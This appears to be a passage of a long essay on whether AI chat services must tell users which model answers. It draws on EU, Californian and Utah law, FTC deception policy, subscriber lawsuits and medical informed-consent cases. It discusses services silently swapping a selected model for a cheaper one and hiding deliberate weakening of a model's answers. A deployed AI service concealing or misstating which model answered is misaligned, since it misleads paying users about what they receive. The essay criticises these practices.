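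One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health advice and companion apps. It also warns that too many notices lead to "banner blindness", the same habituation that the browser researchers measured. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is. The guidelines address whether people know they are talking to an AI, so "I'm an AI" would probably be a sufficient answer even to "Which model are you?"

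California's bot law is much narrower, because it applies only to people who intend to deceive. A bill to widen it, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves before any interaction and "respond truthfully to any query about their identity", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). Read literally, those words could have covered a question about which model was responding, though the bill was aimed at bots that pose as humans. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025).

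California's companion chatbot law, *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, is now in effect and requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, regardless of intent. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, an operator that knows a user is a minor must always give notice and repeat it every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break. In September 2026 the governor also signed *Assembly Bill No. 1609*, on customer service chatbots.

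### Utah's mixture of asking and telling

Utah's original 2024 rule required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer asked, and required people in licensed occupations to disclose it without being asked. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), in force since May 2025, narrowed both requirements.

A customer's question now triggers Utah's disclosure duty only if it is a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Fewer than a third of the responses in *REALITYTEST* asked this directly. "Are you a bot?" would trigger the duty, but "Are you married?" and "Can we video call?" probably wouldn't, although the people who wrote them were trying to find out the same thing.

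Licensed professionals now have to disclose their use of AI without being asked only in high-risk interactions. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision, such as medical or legal advice. The bill's sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, said in Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) that in these settings "the consumer should know up front that they are dealing with AI". But the rule also depends on who provides the service. A doctor whose chatbot advises patients about a drug must tell them at the start that they are dealing with AI, while a company with no medical licence that sells similar advice through a chatbot only has to tell customers who ask.

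Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A business can avoid the fine if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of every interaction and throughout. That gives businesses a good reason to use a standing label instead of relying on the chatbot to answer truthfully. Utah also bars businesses from defending against consumer protection claims by arguing that the AI made the unlawful statement. If a chatbot misled a customer about which model a subscription included, the company couldn't escape liability by blaming the chatbot.

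### Saying which model is answering

None of the five duties in the table requires a service to name its model or tell users when it switches models. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models for regulators and for companies that build products on them. A bank can therefore learn a good deal about the model behind its assistant without having to tell its customers which model it is.

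A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services comes closer to requiring notice of a switch. It sets conditions on changes a business makes to an ongoing digital service beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the customer must not pay extra, and the business must tell the customer clearly about the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the business must also give reasonable advance notice. The customer then has 30 days to cancel free of charge, unless the business lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

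Permanently removing the best model from a paid plan seems to fit this rule well. It is much less clear whether the rule covers switching models for a single message, because a company could argue that switching is part of the service the customer agreed to. The directive also doesn't require the notice to appear on the affected answer, so an email about the new arrangement might satisfy it.

### The tests for misleading customers

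In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It presumes that express claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

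EU law prohibits false claims too, but it also prohibits businesses from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead the consumer to decide differently. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. The decision can be whether to buy a service, pay for it, keep it or use a right under the contract. The European Commission says that a separate directive requires businesses to describe a service's main characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract, and that the use of AI may be one of them. The Commission doesn't discuss whether the particular model could be another.

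The two approaches differ most when a company doesn't mention the model at all. The FTC looks for a false belief the seller helped create, while the EU rule can apply when a customer lacks a fact they need.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a service offers only an automatic mode, says that it "chooses a model for each message", and uses a small model to answer a question about a lease. The user may assume that the strongest model wrote the answer, but the service did nothing to suggest this. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a manufacturer that had failed to warn farmers that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. The FTC declined to treat complete silence as deception, because buyers can have endless mistaken beliefs that the seller did nothing to cause. It instead found the failure unfair under a separate test, which covers practices that cause substantial harm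 that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A weaker answer about a lease would rarely do comparable harm.

The automatic mode would probably be lawful in the EU too, since the service has told users that the model varies and they can decide whether that suits them. That would not hold if the company promised "the best model for every question" while choosing partly by cost, because this is a claim about quality that its routing records could show to be false.

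The law is much clearer when a service replaces a model that someone has paid for. For example, a $100 monthly plan might advertise a model called Alpha. A subscriber selects Alpha, and the menu keeps showing that name, but after a few dozen messages a cheaper model called Beta writes the answers. A reasonable subscriber would assume that the model named in the menu is the one answering. Someone who paid extra for Alpha might well cancel after learning about the switch, or save Alpha for important questions. This looks deceptive under the FTC's test. In the EU, it would be both a false claim and a misleading omission.

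The company might point to a clause in its terms that allows substitutions. But the FTC's policy is that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, and hardly anyone reads such terms. The company might also argue that most people don't care which model answers, citing Altman's figures on how few users chose reasoning models themselves. But the relevant group is people who bought a plan because it included Alpha, and they aren't typical users. Its best defence would be that Beta's answers are just as good, though that would be hard to argue while charging extra for Alpha.

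A truthful label would only partly protect the company from a claim of deception. In *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber complained that GPT-5 kept answering when GPT-4o was selected. The answers were accurately labeled "GPT-5", but the subscriber still called the practice deceptive. FTC policy gives this view some support, because a seller who attracts customers with a false claim can break the law even if the customers later learn the truth. If the plan's advertising had promised GPT-4o, labeling the answers "GPT-5" wouldn't necessarily excuse the false promise.

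Secretly weakening a named model is the hardest case. Suppose that Alpha writes every answer, but the company has cut its thinking time on certain subjects without telling anyone. The name is accurate, but if the company sells Alpha using test scores achieved with full thinking time, customers will reasonably expect similar performance. The FTC treats such half-truths as deceptive, but not complete silence. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic hid its limits on Claude Fable 5, critics felt it had broken a basic expectation that users will either get what they ask for from a tool or be told that they won't. A court might accept that reaction as evidence of what a reasonable customer believes.

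Materiality would be harder to establish. A limit as rare as Fable 5's wouldn't influence most buyers, but it could be decisive for people who build AI systems. The result could depend on whether the company had marketed the model to them.

A safety reason for the hidden limit wouldn't be a defence to a deception claim, because the FTC weighs benefits against harms only when it decides whether a practice is unfair. The company could reduce its legal risk by stating prominently, before anyone pays, that the model gives deliberately weaker answers on certain subjects. Customers still wouldn't know which answers to check.

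### Lawsuits and complaints

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can ask the agency to act, as the privacy group EPIC did in *In re OpenAI* (2024), which accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices. They can also sue under state consumer law or for breach of contract. In 2026 several groups of AI subscribers sued, and one of the cases directly concerns model substitution.

That case is a proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity, filed in federal court in California in June. It alleges that Perplexity sharply reduced the Deep Research feature of its $20-a-month Pro plan and sent subscribers' questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure, according to the Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026). Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, reports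 a further allegation, that Perplexity cut services partway through fixed subscription terms. If so, a notice at the time of the cut would have come too late to help customers decide whether to subscribe.

The suits against Anthropic concern how much service customers got. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) alleges that the company marketed its expensive Claude Max plans deceptively. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that, in a case over the usage offered with its top plans, Anthropic answered that customers were ignoring what its promises stated. A magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", as quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. At this early stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish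 that Anthropic misled anyone.

Another suit is closer to the case of the weakened model. Isabelo Pascual alleges that Anthropic charged Claude subscribers full price but gave them less than they had paid for. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that the complaint cites technical problems, which Anthropic acknowledged, that weakened Claude Code's reasoning in March and April and made it lose context and repeat tasks. Although these were faults rather than a deliberate policy, subscribers who receive worse answers under the same name have much the same problem in either case, and a claim that they didn't get what they paid for may not require proof of intent.

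Lawsuits can also produce evidence that users can't get themselves. If a case gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, which could show which model answered and why. That would help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.5 mini.

Anthropic's defence suggests a weakness in relying on deception law to get companies to name their models. A company that promises "Alpha" can get into trouble if Beta answers, but a promise of "Pro" is vaguer and harder to prove false. Grossman expected a law against lying to make sellers disclose, but if AI users aren't suspicious when a company doesn't name its model, such a law may instead encourage companies to name their models less often.

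### Who is flying the plane

A rule requiring disclosure of the name removes this incentive. American airlines often sell flights that another company operates. In February 2009 a flight sold under the name Continental Connection but operated by a regional airline, Colgan Air, crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The following year Congress wrote into law a requirement to tell passengers which airline will operate their flight.

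Anyone selling a ticket for such a flight must disclose the operator's name before the purchase, without the passenger having to ask. If a journey has several legs, the seller must name the operator of each one. On a website, the names must appear on the first page of search results in an easily visible format, a standard ChatGPT's hover text would hardly meet. Department of Transportation regulations also require sellers on the phone to name the operator when they first offer the flight. The buyer must also get the name in writing at the time of purchase.

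The law also makes failing to name the operator an unfair or deceptive practice in itself. Nobody has to prove that the passenger held a false belief or would have chosen another flight. A similar rule for AI would avoid the arguments over materiality in the invented cases, but it would also apply to harmless switches that users don't care about.

An airline usually knows the operator when it sells the ticket, whereas a router chooses the model after the user has subscribed and sent a message. A chat service therefore couldn't name the model before the sale, except where a plan promises a particular one. EU aviation law's rule on later changes is a closer fit. If the operator changes after booking, the airline or agent that sold the ticket must tell the passenger as soon as possible, and at the latest at check-in, or on boarding for a connecting flight that needs no check-in. A chat service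 could do the same by naming a substitute model before or alongside its first answer, since the service knows by then which model it has used.

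## Whether telling users only when they ask amounts to consent

Airlines must name the operator of a flight even if passengers don't ask. OpenAI took the opposite approach to safety routing in 2025, saying that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. A user who keeps chatting without asking may seem to have accepted whichever model answers. Whether this is consent depends on what consent means, and much of the careful thinking about that comes from medicine.

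### Permission and paperwork

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent" in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to do something, with substantial understanding and largely free from control by others. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules for consent, such as a signature on a form.

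A person can authorise something without giving legally effective consent, and the reverse is also possible. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old named Carol donates a kidney to her twin sister after years of thought and detailed talks with the surgeons. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't legally effective because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at 21. By contrast, a North Carolina statute treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient didn't. Clicking "I agree" on a chat service's terms satisfies a rule much as signing that form does, whether or not the user understood the terms.

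A person can go along with something without authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely follows a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. Authorising something means using one's own authority to let another person act, and accepting some responsibility for the result. The permission can cover a single procedure or let a doctor make every decision about treatment.

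This definition doesn't require disclosure. A doctor who needs an operation may understand it well enough to consent without hearing an explanation. Similarly, a user who already knows when and why a service switches models could authorise the switching without seeing a notice.

Faden and Beauchamp apply the term "informed consent" only to medicine and research, but they accept that the concept could cover any autonomous authorisation, such as letting someone repair an appliance. A user who lets a service choose a model gives this everyday kind of authorisation, though whether the service needs it is a separate question.

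### Doctors who waited for questions

The leading American case on whether patients must ask about risks to be told of them began in 1959, when a 19-year-old FBI clerk named Jerry Canterbury had an operation for back pain. He didn't ask what it involved, but his mother asked whether it was serious, and the surgeon replied "not anymore than any other operation". A day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches years later. The surgeon testified that about 1% of such operations could lead to paralysis, and that telling patients might put them off surgery they needed.

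In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected the idea that patients should have to ask for information. The court said doctors have "a duty to volunteer, if necessary, the information the patient needs". Patients may be ignorant, confused, frightened or ashamed to ask, and few could identify the right questions before a doctor had explained anything. Doctors had to disclose only the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, and could leave out dangers that most people know about, such as infection.

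British courts took longer to reach this view. In 1957 a jury found in favour of a mental hospital that had followed a "practice of saying very little and waiting for questions from the patient". The judge had told the jury that doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reconsidered that rule in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985). A neck operation had left Mrs Sidaway partly paralysed. Her surgeon had probably mentioned the risk to a nerve root, but not the risk, of less than 1%, to her spinal cord. She lost, though the five judges gave different reasons. Lord Bridge thought that doctors must answer specific questions truthfully and fully, but that a doctor who disclosed grave risks only on request would "effectively exclude the patient's right to decide" when it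 mattered most.

Lord Templeman made a better case for relying on questions. He thought a simple description of the operation should have alerted Mrs Sidaway that something could go wrong near her spinal cord, and she could then have asked for details. A surgeon might reasonably avoid pressing those details on an anxious patient who didn't ask, unless the danger was unusual or especially large. This argument works only if the doctor first says enough for the patient to know there is something to ask about.

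The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) settled whether doctors can wait for patients to ask before disclosing a risk. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor believed that most women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean, against their own interests, so she didn't mention it. Mrs Montgomery told the doctor more than once that she was worried about delivering such a large baby. The baby was injured at birth. The Scottish courts had held that a general worry wasn't a specific question, so the doctor had no duty to explain the risk.

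The Supreme Court ruled for Mrs Montgomery and called the reliance on patients' questions "profoundly unsatisfactory". Patients who know the least need information most, but they don't know enough to ask for it, and most patients feel somewhat intimidated by doctors. Relying on questions also leads judges to draw very fine distinctions between asking a question and expressing a worry.

Under the new rule, doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case in which a patient already blind in one eye faced a risk of losing sight in the other.

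Some of this reasoning applies to model switches. A user who thinks ChatGPT is a single model doesn't know there is anything to ask. Someone who writes "you seem different today" has expressed a worry without asking which model is active. Utah's law on AI disclosure makes a similarly fine distinction. Intimidation is less of a problem, because few people are afraid to question a chatbot.

The courts were also protecting people's bodies, and the D.C. Circuit contrasted medical care with ordinary purchases, where "let the buyer beware" may still apply. The rulings therefore don't establish that AI services have the same duty as doctors, but they give good reasons to doubt that people who don't ask have accepted what they don't know.

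### When the missing fact is who acts

A closer parallel to a model switch is the replacement of one surgeon by another, which courts have considered. In the New Jersey Supreme Court case *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), Thomas Perna needed an operation for kidney stones. His urologist, Michael Pirozzi, belonged to a group that shared patients and decided just before each operation who would perform it. The group didn't tell patients about this custom, but if a patient requested a particular member, that surgeon would operate.

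Perna said he had requested Pirozzi, and the consent form he signed named Pirozzi. Two other members of the group, who didn't know that the form named only Pirozzi, operated while he was off duty. Perna didn't learn who had operated until complications brought him back to the hospital more than three weeks later.

The group's custom was much like routing with disclosure on request, since the group chose surgeons by a method patients didn't know about and accommodated anyone who spoke up. The court found nothing to suggest that Perna knew about the custom, and held that patients have a right to know who will operate. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery, an unlawful touching, even if the operation is skilful and helps the patient. The New Jersey Superior Court has since confirmed that good intentions make no difference. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial,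 so it didn't decide what Perna and his doctors had agreed.

The court also described an acceptable way to run such a group. The doctors can explain that any of them may operate, and the patient can then accept all of them or only some. The American Medical Association tells surgeons to inform patients when others will take part and to get the patients' consent.

The right has limits. In the New Jersey Superior Court's *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, the trial judge had rejected a claim from a patient who got the surgeon he agreed to but was wrong about who would assist. The patient had no proof that the substitution injured him. A small model that only titles a conversation is more like that assistant than the surgeon.

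Patients can also learn about a substitution too late. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Patient's Rights Revisited* (2015), a law firm's note on an English county court case, describes how Kathleen Jones waited for a back operation, on her GP's advice, so that a highly regarded surgeon could perform it. On the day, when she was already in her hospital gown, a nurse told her that a different surgeon would operate. She went ahead because she felt "beyond the point of no return", and the operation left her with permanent nerve damage. The judge found that she would have refused if she had known earlier. The hospital told her without being asked, but too late for her to make a real choice.

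The battery cases show how permission for one person to act can fail to cover another person. Switching models can't be battery, though, because an AI's answer doesn't touch anyone's body.

### The argument against relying on questions

The case against treating on-request disclosure as consent can be set out in five steps:

1. Users consent to a switch only if they intentionally authorise it, either at the time or in advance.
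2. They can't authorise a switch unless they know that it has happened or could happen.
3. Under on-request disclosure, users learn about switches only by asking.
4. Users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask.
5. Therefore, the silence of these users isn't acceptance.

The first step relies on Faden and Beauchamp's definition, which *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges for clinical research. Under that model, consent can be valid if the parties dealt with each other fairly, even if one of them didn't fully understand the agreement. Telling users about a switch only when they ask is hard to call fair if the switch matters to them, though a company might argue that truthful answers are enough. The company knows about every switch and can disclose it with little effort, while many users don't know that switches happen.

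A more practical objection is that most software changes need no consent. Nobody expects a search company to ask permission before it adjusts its rankings. This is a good objection, but the first step covers only what consent is, not when it is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that acting without consent is impermissible at least when the intervention is "substantial, not trivial". Faden and Beauchamp likewise expect doctors to make many routine, low-risk decisions on their own.

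Much routing by difficulty is equally minor, because at worst the user gets a slightly poorer answer and can try again. A service doesn't need consent for that, so failing to obtain it isn't a flaw in on-request disclosure. Consent matters more when a switch replaces a model the user selected, or makes an answer worse in a way that could affect an important decision. The Montgomery test supports this, because users who select a particular model have shown the service that the model matters to them.

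Mentioning model switching in the terms of service doesn't establish consent, though companies could say it lets users know. Few people read those terms, and nobody can give permission without knowing they are giving it. Faden and Beauchamp do allow broad permission given in advance, but permission covers only what the person understood it to cover. Permission to switch models in a crisis therefore isn't permission to switch after any emotional message.

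ChatGPT users could also find out the model's name by hovering over a button, and Codex users could check their logs. But people need a reason to look just as they need a reason to ask, so the argument still works if its third step is changed to "by asking or looking".

Users sometimes have a reason to ask. They may be curious, or notice that the service has suddenly become slower, as one Codex subscriber did. But suspicion often doesn't lead people to ask directly. Only 31% of the responses in *REALITYTEST* included a direct question.

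Users can care which model is responding without suspecting that it has changed. A subscriber who pays for a particular model may never ask, because the menu still shows its name. This weakens the defense that on-request disclosure gives the information to everyone who cares about it and spares everyone else. The users who benefit most already know about routing, which is the same problem the UK Supreme Court identified with patients.

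Asking also takes more effort than reading a label. In the worked example, a user who wanted to identify the weaker model's 20 answers would have had to ask about all 100. That information was worth 4 checks, or 20 minutes at five minutes each, so asking would save time only if each question took less than 12 seconds. Truthful replies are still useful to someone who suspects that the model changed for a particular answer, and a service that discloses nothing else should at least provide them.

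Users' silence about a model switch is much better evidence that they accept it when most of them have seen a notice. Suppose half of all users would object to a switch if they knew about it, and everyone who knows and objects says so. If 10% of users know, 95 out of every 100 stay silent, and 45 of those 95 would have objected. If 80% know, 60 stay silent, and only 10 of those would have objected. Even then, silence isn't proof of acceptance, because some people put up with changes they dislike to avoid the trouble of complaining.

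### Reasons for saying nothing

Some users would rather not see a notice every time the model changes. The Supreme Court allows for a similar preference in medicine. A doctor needn't discuss risks with a patient who doesn't want to hear about them, but the patient has to make that clear. A chat service could let users turn notices off, but it can't infer that they want this if they don't know the model changes. It can also label the answer without interrupting anyone.

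Doctors have also objected that appointments are too short for explaining risks. The Supreme Court replied that the law should make even hurried doctors have the discussion. The objection is even weaker for an AI service, which can add the model's name to an answer automatically.

A more serious worry is that a notice could harm someone in a crisis. Both the D.C. Circuit and the UK Supreme Court let doctors withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but not just because the patient might refuse a treatment they recommend. Mrs Montgomery's doctor gave that as her main reason for withholding information. The D.C. Circuit also required the doctor to produce evidence that the exception applied.

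By the same standard, an AI company could leave out a notice if it had good reason to think the notice itself would hurt a distressed user, but not just because users might switch back to a model it considered less suitable. A doctor also judges how a particular patient will react, whereas ChatGPT's router reportedly rerouted many messages that were merely emotional. Even if a notice would have been harmful at that moment, the company could have explained the routing beforehand.

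### When disclosure on request could be enough

If ignorance prevents silence from counting as consent, a service could solve the problem by making sure users know enough to ask. The medical cases suggest five conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | What a chat service could do |
|---|---|---|
| Users know that the model can change | People can't authorise something they have never heard of | Say so beside the model picker, as well as in the terms |
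| Something prompts them to ask | Lord Templeman assumed that the surgeon's explanation would alert the patient | Show the word "Auto" or a small mark beside the answer |
| They get a true answer | Canterbury's mother asked and got false reassurance | Take the answer from the service's records, so that the model doesn't have to guess |
| They have time to act | Mrs Jones learned about the substitute just before her operation | Make the information available before the user relies on the answer |
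| They have a real alternative | Someone who can't refuse is submitting, not giving permission | Let users switch back, wait or stop without losing their work |

A service that meets all five conditions has already volunteered the most important fact, that the model can change, so users have to ask only for details. A service that reveals nothing until someone asks can't meet the first condition, except with users who learned elsewhere that the model can change.

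Faden and Beauchamp also hold that, other things being equal, a consent rule is better if it produces more genuine authorisations, counts fewer people as consenting when they haven't authorised anything, and rejects fewer people who have. A rule that treats silence as consent counts everyone who never suspected a switch as having agreed to it. If users must confirm every switch, they soon learn to click through the confirmation boxes, and those who have already chosen automatic mode have to agree again and again. One clear choice in advance, followed by an unobtrusive label on each answer, would probably work better than either rule.

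### Automatic mode, distress and a replaced model

Someone who chooses "Auto" from a menu that explains what it does has broadly authorised the service to choose the model, like a patient who agrees to any surgeon in a group. The setting's name is a reminder that the model can vary. If an answer seems poor, the user can ask which model wrote it, resend the question or choose a model by hand. GitHub makes the exchange even clearer by giving a discount to customers who let it choose. Telling users only when they ask can be enough here, as long as the service can identify the model that wrote an earlier answer as well as the active one.

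People who get automatic mode by default and have never opened the menu haven't chosen it, so they haven't given this permission. Those who did choose it may expect the service to match the model to a question's difficulty, but not to their mood. Turley's comparison of the two kinds of routing therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's users had agreed to both.

Suppose a woman had written to ChatGPT late one night in September 2025 about the end of her marriage, and the service had moved her message to a stricter model. She probably wouldn't have known that this could happen, and nothing would have prompted her to ask. If she had asked, ChatGPT might truthfully have named her usual model, because the router would already have switched back. Even a paying subscriber who found out couldn't have turned the routing off. We therefore couldn't tell from her silence whether she accepted the switch.

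There would still be a strong case for switching to the most suitable model immediately, without permission, if her message suggested that her life was in danger. For a similar reason, doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without obtaining consent, but that doesn't mean the patient consented. A message about a divorce is seldom an emergency, so the service could explain in advance that it may use another model for sensitive subjects, and put the model's name on the answer. It wouldn't have to announce that it had classified her as distressed.

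A developer who pays for a particular model and selects it has given a much narrower permission, as Perna did by signing a form that named Pirozzi. Suppose a weaker model replaces it halfway through a day's work on a payment system, while the menu still shows the original. If the developer asks that evening which model responded, a truthful answer will help them find the code that needs checking. But some of that code may already be in use, and learning about the switch afterward doesn't mean the developer consented to it.

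A notice when the switch happens would help, but it could leave the developer in much the same position as Mrs Jones if the only alternative were to miss a deadline. The service could avoid this by asking, when the developer first selects the model, whether to continue with a named substitute or pause after a usage limit or a safety check. Anthropic's apps have a setting like this for flagged messages, but automatic switching is on by default, so users who have never seen the setting haven't authorised the switch. If the developer hasn't chosen in advance, the service should pause and ask before the substitute's first answer.
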